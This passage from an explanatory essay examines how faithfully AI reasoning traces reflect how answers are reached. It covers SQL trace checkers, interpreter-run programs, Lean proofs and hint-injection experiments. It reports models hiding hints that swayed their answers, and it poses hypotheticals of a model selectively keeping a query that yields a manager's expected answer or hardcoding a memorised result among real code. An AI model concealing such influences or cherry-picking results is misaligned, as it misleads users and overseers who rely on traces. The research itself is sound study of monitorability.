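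The figures could have a more mundane explanation. The system selected an operation on only 77.5% of problems, the same rate at which predicates passed. If it selected no operation on the rest, their contracts had nothing to violate and could have passed by default. In another test, the system reached its goal 86.6% of the time with or without the predicate checks, although a separate table lists the full system's rate as 100%. The results section doesn't report answer accuracy, so readers can't sort these outputs into the four combinations. The study only weakly supports the idea that a trace can be well formed and still wrong. The query that totals revenue shows this more clearly.

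### Lucky queries or false alarms?

The 35 correct answers with failed traces have two possible explanations. The checker may have correctly rejected wrong queries that returned the right rows by luck, or it may have rejected sound queries. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the 35, and the important question is how many.

Some incorrect queries do return the right answer by luck. Zhu and Choi describe a question about the average value of a customer's orders. The reference query added up the prices of the items in each order and averaged the totals. The model's query left out the grouping by order and averaged the prices of individual items. Both returned the same number because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. A structural checker would correctly fail the model's query for its missing grouping.

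But 35 of the 127 failed queries that ran (28%) returned the right rows, which seems high if all 127 were wrong. In tests by Rai and colleagues, buggy queries returned the right result far less often on larger databases, and BIRD's databases are large. The comparison is rough, because the rate also depends on the kind of bug, but it suggests that some of the 35 queries were sound.

Dutta and Moharir explain that their CAIT rate counts both confirmed mismatches and cases where the checker could not establish that the query was equivalent to the reference. They caution that the rate "should not be interpreted as the prevalence of semantically wrong programs alone". A CAIT rate of 55% therefore does not mean that 55% of the correct answers came from wrong queries.

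### Searching for a database that separates two queries

An equivalence checker compares what two queries do, whatever their wording. VeriEQL, the checker that Klopfenstein and colleagues extended, makes this manageable by limiting the number of rows. For queries Q₁ and Q₂, it asks whether

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every database D with at most K rows in each table.

Suppose one query selects identification numbers above 1 and another selects those above 2. With K = 1, the table has a single row containing a number x. The first query returns x if x > 1, and the second returns it if x > 2, so the queries differ only if x is greater than 1 but not greater than 2. A solver looks for a whole number that satisfies both conditions and finds x = 2, so a table containing only the number 2 is a counterexample. If no number had worked, the queries would have been equivalent for tables of one row, and the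 checker would have moved on to tables with two rows.

Klopfenstein and colleagues tried tables of up to five rows. When the checker found a counterexample, it took less than four seconds on average. Because the solver's model of SQL is imperfect, they then ran both queries on each proposed database. For the query about the most viewed post, the solver had proposed a database with two posts whose view counts were missing, and predicted that the two queries would return different names. SQLite returned the same name for both queries. For each system, running the queries confirmed between 93% and 96% of the proposed counterexamples.

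Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. A query that returns every row and one that returns only the first ten give the same result on any five-row table, so this search could not distinguish them. The checker also can't handle some SQL features, including functions that rank rows. It could encode about 95% of the relevant BIRD query pairs, but only 51% to 61% of those from Spider 2.0, a benchmark with harder questions.

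Klopfenstein and colleagues found counterexamples for 207 (19%) of the 1,094 queries that had returned the right rows for the top-scoring system in their study. Calculated from the published accuracies, the share ranges from 15% to 21% across all ten systems. In the sample the researchers inspected by hand, the system's query was at fault in 26% of cases. If the same rate applies to the 207, about 5% of the top system's correct answers came from a clearly wrong query, and a few more are in doubt because the question was ambiguous.

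Zhu and Choi found a higher rate when they applied VeriEQL to queries that the model Kimi-K2.6 wrote during training. Of the queries that returned the right rows, the checker refuted 28.8% to 38.4% at different points, with an average of 32.8%. Their reference queries came from a training set that SQL experts had corrected, so faulty references are a less likely explanation. But corrected references are more demanding. For example, many of the corrections made a query return every tied row instead of one. A model's query that ignores ties will match such a reference until a tie occurs.

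Neither rate can substitute for Haiku's, because the models and setups differ. Both are well below the 53% (35 of 66) that the structural checker flagged, which fits the suspicion that it raises many false alarms. But Haiku, with its simple prompts, may also have written more lucky queries than systems built for the task.

### When the reference is wrong

A faulty reference can also make the structural checker fail a sound query, even when that query returns the same rows as the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues identified 36 questions on which all ten systems returned the same rows as the reference but wrote queries that were not equivalent to it. The reference was faulty in 31 cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. When many independent systems disagree with a reference in this way, the reference is more likely to be wrong than the systems are.

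Estimates of how many BIRD examples contain errors vary widely. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random examples from the development set by hand and found 34% of the reference annotations incorrect. They estimate 37% for the whole set, using an automatic method that compares each reference with queries from several language models. They list earlier audits with rates from 7% to over 50%, and attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another review, in which annotators corrected 412 examples. The largest group of these had errors only in the SQL.

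BIRD's team released a revised development set in November 2025, but Zhou and colleagues found that 47 of the 68 errors in their sample remained. If Dutta and Moharir's 100 questions are typical of BIRD Mini-Dev, Jin and Zhu's audit implies that about half have an error in the question, the hint or the reference query. Not all of these errors would change the outcome of a trace check, but they are common enough to account for some of the 35 cases.

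### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test is to examine the 35 queries that produced correct answers but had failed traces. An equivalence checker could compare each one with a corrected reference query. Zhu and Choi already used such references, from a version of BIRD Mini-Dev in which experts had corrected 26.5% of the reference queries and many of the questions and hints. If the checker proved two queries equivalent on all databases up to a reasonable size, the failed trace would probably be a false alarm. If it found a database on which their results differed, the researchers could run both queries on it to confirm the difference.

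People would still have to judge the counterexamples. For example, the two queries about the most viewed post give different results if that post has no listed owner. Whether this matters depends on what the question means and whether such posts can exist. SQL experts could read each question and decide whether the model's query answers it. They should not know whether the trace had passed, and the 31 correct answers with passing traces should be mixed in with the 35. This would show how often the structural checker raises false alarms and how often it misses a wrong query.

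Suppose the experts judge a share w of the 35 queries wrong, and a share m of the 31. The proportion of correct answers that came from wrong queries would be

(35w + 31m) / 66.

If w were 90% and m were 10%, the result would be 52%, and the published CAIT rates would be about right. If w were only 30% and m were still 10%, the result would be 21%, and most of the failed traces would be false alarms.

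An estimate of w from 35 cases would still be imprecise. If the experts judged 18 of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 69%. The same question may also appear up to three times, once for each prompting method. Running the study on all of BIRD Mini-Dev would give about five times as many cases.

The 91 wrong answers with passing traces need a similar review. If many of the queries behind them found the right records but returned an extra column, the answer comparison was too strict. If they used the wrong threshold or counted duplicates, the trace checker passed computations that did not answer the question.

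## If the answer is computed by running the trace, is the account then faithful?

When a database runs a model's query and returns "North", the answer comes directly from running the query. A paragraph of reasoning has no such link to the answer that follows it. Researchers began building this link into language-model systems in 2022, at first because models were bad at arithmetic. It makes the account of how the program led to the answer faithful by construction, but doesn't explain how the model came to write the program.

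### Letting an interpreter do the sums

In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues showed a model a few word problems whose solutions were short Python programs. The model then wrote a program for a new problem, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs such programs, computed the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues proposed much the same design that month in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022). For the earlier problem about how long Jo needs to finish a book, the program could be:

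```python
pages_left = 210 - 90
pages_per_hour = 90 - 60
print(pages_left / pages_per_hour)
```

It prints 4.0, the number of hours of reading left.

OpenAI's Codex model solved 72% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, when it wrote programs, and about 66% when it reasoned in prose. When Gao and colleagues replaced the numbers with much larger ones, it solved about 61% with programs and about 20% in prose. Larger numbers leave the reasoning unchanged, so most of the extra drop in prose accuracy probably came from arithmetic errors that an interpreter would have avoided.

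In another test, Codex had to write the program and then work out its output without an interpreter, and it got only about 23% of the GSM8K problems right. So for most of the problems it solved with an interpreter, Codex probably didn't have the answer before the program ran. This inference is weaker for newer models, since even a small one can often guess the answer to a competition problem without any working.

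*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, presents a two-stage system designed specifically for faithfulness. In the first stage, translation, a language model breaks the question into smaller questions in English and writes code for them. In the second, a conventional program runs the code and returns the answer. This program is a Python interpreter for arithmetic, a planner for planning problems and a logic engine for some factual questions. The system beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. The researchers claim faithfulness only for the second stage and acknowledge that translation remains opaque.

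Later systems kept the interpreter, but it often no longer computes the whole answer. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate logic puzzles for formal solvers and repair its translation when a solver returns an error message. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the model itself supplies the result of any line that Python can't run, such as a test for whether a remark is sarcastic, and the program doesn't show how the model reached that result. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model alternate between prose and programs, read each output and write the final answer itself. Assistants that can run code commonly work this way, and the guarantee then covers only the program's output. The model can misread or ignore that output, so someone has to check that the answer follows from it.

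### What the interpreter guarantees

If the second line of Jo's program had repeated the earlier solution's mistake, `60 - 90`, the interpreter would have printed −4.0 instead of dropping the minus sign. Every number it prints comes from the lines it ran, so it can't silently correct a step or jump to a remembered result. Anyone can change a line and see exactly how the answer would have changed. Finding out whether a model's answer depends on a sentence in its written reasoning takes an experiment on the model.

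The guarantee doesn't extend to the English in the program. Python ignores comments, and renaming `pages_per_hour` to `x` throughout the program wouldn't change the result. Meaningful names do seem to help the model write the code, since Gao and colleagues found that models did worse when the example programs had meaningless ones. But someone who reads only the comments and names can be misled, because a comment such as "exclude trial accounts" can appear above a line that includes them.

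### A program that prints a remembered answer

The earlier question about how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both has the answer 41. A model that remembers this could write:

```python
# Count the numbers from 1 to 100
# divisible by 3 or 5 but not both.
answer = 41
print(answer)
```

This program is executable, replayable because it prints 41 every time, and answer-consistent because the model's answer is also 41. But it doesn't show why the answer is 41. It fails operator fidelity because answering the question requires counting, and the program doesn't count.

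Oddly, the program may still be a faithful account. If the model recalled the number, a line that sets the answer to 41 reports that accurately, and only the comment misleads. Compare a program that does the work:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 101):
    if (n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0):
        count += 1
print(count)
```

Here `n % 3 == 0` tests whether n is divisible by 3, and `!=` requires exactly one of the two tests to succeed. A model that had already memorized the answer, 41, could write the same program. The user's answer would still come from the loop, because if the loop had printed 47, the user would have received 47. But a reader couldn't tell from the program that the model had memorized the answer.

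The two-line version is easy to spot. A longer program can hide the same trick among real calculations:

```python
either = [n for n in range(1, 101) if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0]
both = [n for n in either if n % 15 == 0]
answer = len(either) - len(both)
answer = 41
print(answer)
```

The first three lines compute the right number, and the fourth overwrites it. Program slicing exposes this by keeping only the lines that can affect a chosen value, which here are the last two. Slicing wouldn't help with `print(50 - 9)`, because every part of it affects the output even though none of it relates to the question. To catch that, someone has to compare the operations with the request or run the program on a different range. The loop, for example, gives 80 for the numbers up to 200. It is a warning sign if the program has no range to change.

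### Why did the model write this program?

Even when a program computes the answer, the model may have chosen that program because of the answer it gives. Suppose the analyst who asks which region has the highest revenue per customer adds that her manager expects it to be North. North leads if the query leaves out customers who bought nothing, South leads if it counts them, and both are fair readings of the request. A model that can run queries could try both, keep the one that returns North, and save only that query.

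The saved query is defensible and did produce the answer, but it doesn't show why the model chose it. An analyst who knew the reason would trust the answer less. A complete log would contain the discarded query but not the reason for the choice. If the model could guess the results without running anything, even a complete log would contain no discarded query.

A company can make this harder by having the model commit to its plan before it sees any data, as Dutta and Moharir recommend. That wouldn't remove every influence on the choice. The model might exclude trial accounts because the analyst asked it to, or because queries on similar tables in its training data usually did. Both reasons would lead to the same line of SQL, but if the analyst asked to include trial accounts, only a model that was following the request would get it right.

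### A verifier that cannot see the question

Most explanations are in prose, which no interpreter can run. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tries to make them executable by giving the steps to a second system that has to reach the answer from them alone. Each explanation is a list of operations, each with its variables and a short description. It may not state the final answer or any intermediate value, a rule that would exclude the program that prints 41.

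The second system, which Yang calls a blind verifier, receives the steps but not the original problem. A language model interprets each step, while conventional tools do the arithmetic and matching. If the result matches the reference answer, Yang counts the explanation as trustworthy.

Yang tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 problems from each of six benchmarks, using four ways of prompting for the steps. GPT-4o-mini was also the language model in the verifier. The table gives averages over the four prompts. Its last column covers only problems that GPT-4o-mini originally answered correctly.

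| Benchmark | Type of problem | Original answers correct | Verifier also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 93.2% | 98.1% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 75.6% | 95.4% |
| CRUXEval | Predicting what code does | 44.9% | 94.9% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 24.0% | 38.5% |

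On BBH, the choice of prompt had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on how many of the correct answers the verifier recovered. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, 71.5% of the original answers were correct, and the verifier recovered 96% of those. With a prompt that asked for a plan first, 70.0% were correct, but the verifier recovered only 46% of those.

Yang calls the unrecovered answers hidden failures and treats their rate as a measure of faithfulness, but I think the test measures whether the steps are sufficient. On HotpotQA, a model might correctly recall who directed a film and where that person was born. A step such as "find the director's birthplace" could describe this accurately, but a verifier that lacks the fact can't carry it out. Yang accepts that these questions need outside facts that the steps can't contain, so the low score on HotpotQA is weak evidence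 about whether the steps were faithful.

An unfaithful explanation can also pass verification. A verifier that followed Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook steps for 36 + 59 would get 95 and count the explanation as trustworthy, although the model had added the numbers another way. But the verifier would reject a faithful account of a mistake, because following it would lead to the wrong answer.

In a comparison of seven models, the verifier correctly answered 16 of the 65 BBH problems that GPT-4.1-nano, the model it was checking, had got wrong. The model's steps may have been sound until it made a mistake at the end. But the verifier may also have repaired bad steps or guessed correctly, which is easy on puzzles with few possible answers. Yang acknowledges that the verifier is only as reliable as the language model that interprets the steps.

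### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes the need to trust an interpreter of prose. An author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Unless it has a bug, the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, so a careful reader checks for `sorry` and for any extra axioms.

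This makes a complete Lean proof the strongest kind of trace for validity. What it certifies is the formal statement, and that may differ from the statement people had in mind. Lean accepts this line, for example:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which has no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 in ℕ as 0, and the line is true by that definition. An author who writes ℕ where the problem needs ordinary subtraction can end up with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

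Leaving out a condition can make a hard problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version requires only one of the two numbers to be prime, the proof takes one line, because 2 is prime and every such number is 2 plus another number. The kernel would accept that proof. Specialists in formal statements make such mistakes often enough to plan for them. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the page for a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, invites contributors to fix "misformalisations".

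A Lean proof also needn't resemble the way anyone found the result. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments to its AI system and says that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. The model formalised each argument only after the manuscript was ready, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Lean proofs written at that stage can't have helped the model find the arguments. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution, but the Lean kernel doesn't check it.

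Mathematicians also tidy up their proofs and leave out the failed attempts, and readers don't doubt a theorem because of this.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026. OpenAI announced new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and said it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to come. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to figures from OpenAI's repository in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

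For the other results, readers depend on the written argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned some of these could contain errors and withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

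In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. On its own, this is weak evidence that formalising prevents errors, because one mistake spread to all three, so they amount to a single case, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof. A better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalised results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign, although it wouldn't have detected a wrong sign in the theorem's statement or in a definition.

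Checking the rest by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he considered seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even when a Lean proof exists, the accompanying paper may describe a different argument. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code still reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have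 produced two distinct proofs.

If so, the written proof may be valid too, but the Lean certificate doesn't support it, so mathematicians have to check it as they would any other paper. They also can't use it as a guide to the code.

For the October results, OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Free Press Journal, the summaries are abridged and cover ten of the 372 families. They are the only part of the release meant to describe how the model got its results, and readers can't check them against the original reasoning because nobody outside the company has seen it.

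Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need a faithful account of how the proof was found, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem. A faithful account matters in a dispute over where an idea came from. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. The Lean proof can't help settle that dispute, because the kernel would accept the same code whoever had the idea.

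## How can one test whether the model relied on its written reasoning?

When a model reasons in prose, no interpreter computes the answer from the written steps, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the model relied on them. They change something the model reads, either its own trace or the question, and see how this affects the answer.

Two kinds of experiment on chains of thought go back to 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the chains of thought themselves in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

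### Editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one algebra question, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. To find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%.

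Researchers have tested this by deleting everything in the trace after a given sentence and asking the model for its answer straight away. They repeated the test with the cut after each sentence and with the whole trace removed. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably did not decide the answer.

To insert an error, researchers had a language model rewrite one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, deleted everything after that sentence, and let the original model continue from there. In the TV question, the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The wrong number changed its answer, which is good evidence that it was using the trace.

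Two further tests look for ways in which a trace could help the model without informing the reader.

| Change to the trace | Possibility under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning | Varied widely between tasks |
| Insert an error | The model ignores what it has written | Varied widely, with the tasks in nearly the same order |
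| Reword it | The model stores information in its choice of words, where readers can't see it | Performance stayed about the same |
| Replace it with dots | Writing anything at all helps, because it gives the model more time to calculate | The dots did not improve accuracy |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the set with the TV question, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A trace could influence answers without improving them much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, cutting the trace short changed more answers than on any set except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

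Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models relied less on their traces on most tasks. The researchers describe each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, so a trace that passes them all may still be unfaithful in some other way.

### Why the answer may stay the same

If an edit doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the trace, or it may have had another way to get the same information. In the earlier problem about how long Jo needs to finish a book, someone could delete "Jo reads 30 pages an hour" from the trace, and the model could still work out the pace from the question, even if it had relied on that sentence when it was there. Two sentences may also contain the same fact, so that deleting either one changes nothing but deleting both might.

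The model may also correct the error. If someone changes Jo's pace to 20 pages an hour, the model may continue with "Wait, 90 − 60 is 30" and reach the correct answer of 4 hours. In this test, the unchanged answer counts as a sign that the model ignored its trace, even though it had to read the trace to notice the mistake. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue writing after the planted error, so it could make such corrections.

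In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models. On school word problems, removing a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time but Kimi-K2.5's only about 1% of the time. Kimi still got 96% of the problems right with written reasoning and only 2% without it. When shown only one sentence from its trace, it reached the same answer 91% of the time. Kimi therefore appears to have relied on its trace as a whole, with enough redundancy that losing one sentence rarely mattered.

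The 2% is suspicious, though. When Kimi had to say whether film reviews were positive or negative without reasoning first, it got only 3% right. A model that merely couldn't reason would guess and score near 50%, so Kimi probably wasn't giving usable answers. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter formatting instructions, got scores near zero, and conclude that Kimi can't answer without its steps. But that doesn't explain why it did so much worse than chance.

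### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers ask a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that they added six kinds of hint to exam questions and graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

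Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of the rate.

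The rate also varied with the type of hint and the method of judging. In Young's second method, any trace containing a telltale word such as "professor" counted as acknowledging the hint, and three other models voted on the rest.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
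| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer.

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. A trace that mentions the professor but then presents the same answer as independently reached would pass the word search. Sonnet might reject that trace, because it was judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The choice of method also affects how models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under Sonnet's judgments and first under the other method.

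Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

A user who sees only the final reply learns much less about the hints. In a rougher keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the count alone can't show that the model withheld the hint on purpose.

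The hint test also works only if the hint caused the switch. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave two small models hints that pointed to the right answer on problems the models had got wrong. They then took the problems where a model switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint, and asked them again with no hint. The models solved 59% of them, so many of the switches might have happened anyway. Accidental switches should be rarer in Young's test, because his hints pointed to wrong answers and he removed deliberate randomness from the models' output. But one run with the hint and one without can't rule them out.

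The hint test gives no result if the answer doesn't change. The same is true of a related test from 2023, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses on written explanations. The experimenter inserts a random adjective into the question. If the answer changes, the new explanation should contain the adjective, but if the answer stays the same, the adjective's absence from the explanation isn't evidence either way.

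### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation, so a trace may omit the professor's hint and still contain steps the model used.

Three small models received hints from a professor, hints in a metadata tag, and hints that marked answers with black squares. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the trace didn't mention the hint. Three further tests checked whether the models had relied on those traces to reach their answers.

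The first test replaced each trace with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In two larger models, replacing the trace with black squares changed up to 72% of the answers, while replacing it with a metadata tag changed almost none, except for one model on one set of questions. These results suggest that the models used some of the traces. The percentages may be a little too high, because dots are unusual input for a model and might themselves disturb the answer.

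Second, Zaman and Srivastava had the models write many traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma model and the professor hint, this probability was close to 90% with 16 traces. They take the increase with more traces as a sign that many traces were only incomplete.

I find this less convincing, because the probability rises with more attempts whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If each trace independently has a 13.4% chance of mentioning it, the probability that at least one of 16 does is

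1 − (1 − 0.134)^16 ≈ 0.90.

A user who reads one of these traces still has an 86.6% chance of not learning about the professor. For the black squares and the metadata tag, the small models' curves stayed nearly flat. Zaman and Srivastava argue that occasional, random mentions would have made all the curves rise similarly. But if a model mentions a hint only once in 1,000 traces, the probability of at least one mention in 16 traces is 1.6%, so that curve would also look flat.

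Their judge's errors add to the doubt. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. False alarms also become more likely over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of traces that don't mention the hint, it would report at least one in 56% of sets of 16 such traces. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test using only traces that contained no hint words, and their conclusion held. They don't report the same check for the curves.

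The third test is the most informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Call the original question x and the question with the hint x_h. Call the traces the model writes for them c and c_h, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over the questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

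Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving the hint out but using the trace written with the hint present raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Only the trace has changed in the second comparison, so it must have caused the increase.

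With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though these traces didn't mention the professor. With the metadata tag, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger. Qwen-3-32B, one of the larger models, had a negative indirect effect with that tag, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

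Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but that doesn't make it a good account of why the model gave the answer. In the example of the analyst whose manager expects the answer to be North, the model might write a one-sided argument for North because of that remark, then take its answer from the argument. The trace would be faithful about the steps that led to the answer, but unfaithful in leaving out the manager's remark, which the model relied on and the analyst would want to know about. The omission matters especially to someone who reads traces to catch bad behaviour, because a trace's usefulness for that purpose, called monitorability, depends on what it mentions.

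### Following the information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a way to describe these tests without reference to any particular hint. Information can travel from the prompt P to the answer A through the chain of thought C, or it can go straight from P to A. They want as much of it as possible to pass through the chain of thought, and they set three conditions:

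- The trace is sufficient if it determines the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures how uncertain the answer remains for someone who knows the trace.
- The trace is complete if the prompt adds nothing to it. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I measures how much the prompt would still tell that person about the answer.
- The trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

A trace can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes a clear argument for it. The trace is sufficient because a reader can predict the answer from the argument, but it isn't necessary because the model would have given the same answer without it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of sufficiency, ERASER, a 2020 benchmark in which models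 answer from extracted passages alone.

A trace can meet all three conditions and still not mention the hint. Suppose the manager's remark leads the model to write an argument that ends "so the answer is North", without mentioning the remark, and the model copies its answer from that line. The trace then determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the line would change the answer. Jia and colleagues use a hidden hint as their main example of an incomplete trace, but by their definition the trace is incomplete only if the hint also affects the answer in some way other than through the trace.

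To measure completeness and necessity, researchers stop the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, or on the trace, and measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. Other measures use gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each piece of text. If the answer is much more sensitive to the trace than to the prompt, it probably came through the trace.

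Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. A panel of four leading models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency measure and both gradient measures. But blocking the trace changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, so Qwen would count as less faithful on that test.

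Redundancy might explain this, if Qwen could often reach the same answer without its trace. The researchers conclude only that this measure is biased and shouldn't be used alone to compare models. The other measures' successes are also modest evidence, because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

### Do the tests work equally well on right and wrong answers?

Angdembay and colleagues compared automatic measures of faithfulness with people's judgements, using FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 labeled traces from four models. People had judged 45% of the traces with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. Wrong answers accounted for 69% of the unfaithful traces.

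The researchers scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the AUROC separately for traces with correct answers and traces with wrong answers.

| Way of detecting unfaithful traces | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
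|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Best automatic measures | up to 0.65 | 0.63–0.67 | Not detectably above 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Overall, knowing only that the answer was wrong worked at least as well as the automatic measures. Those measures were moderately useful for correct answers, but there was no sign that they worked for wrong ones. A small effect is still possible, since the uncertainty range for one of them reached about 0.60. The judge, which read the question and the trace but didn't see the answer key, did better on both correct and wrong answers.

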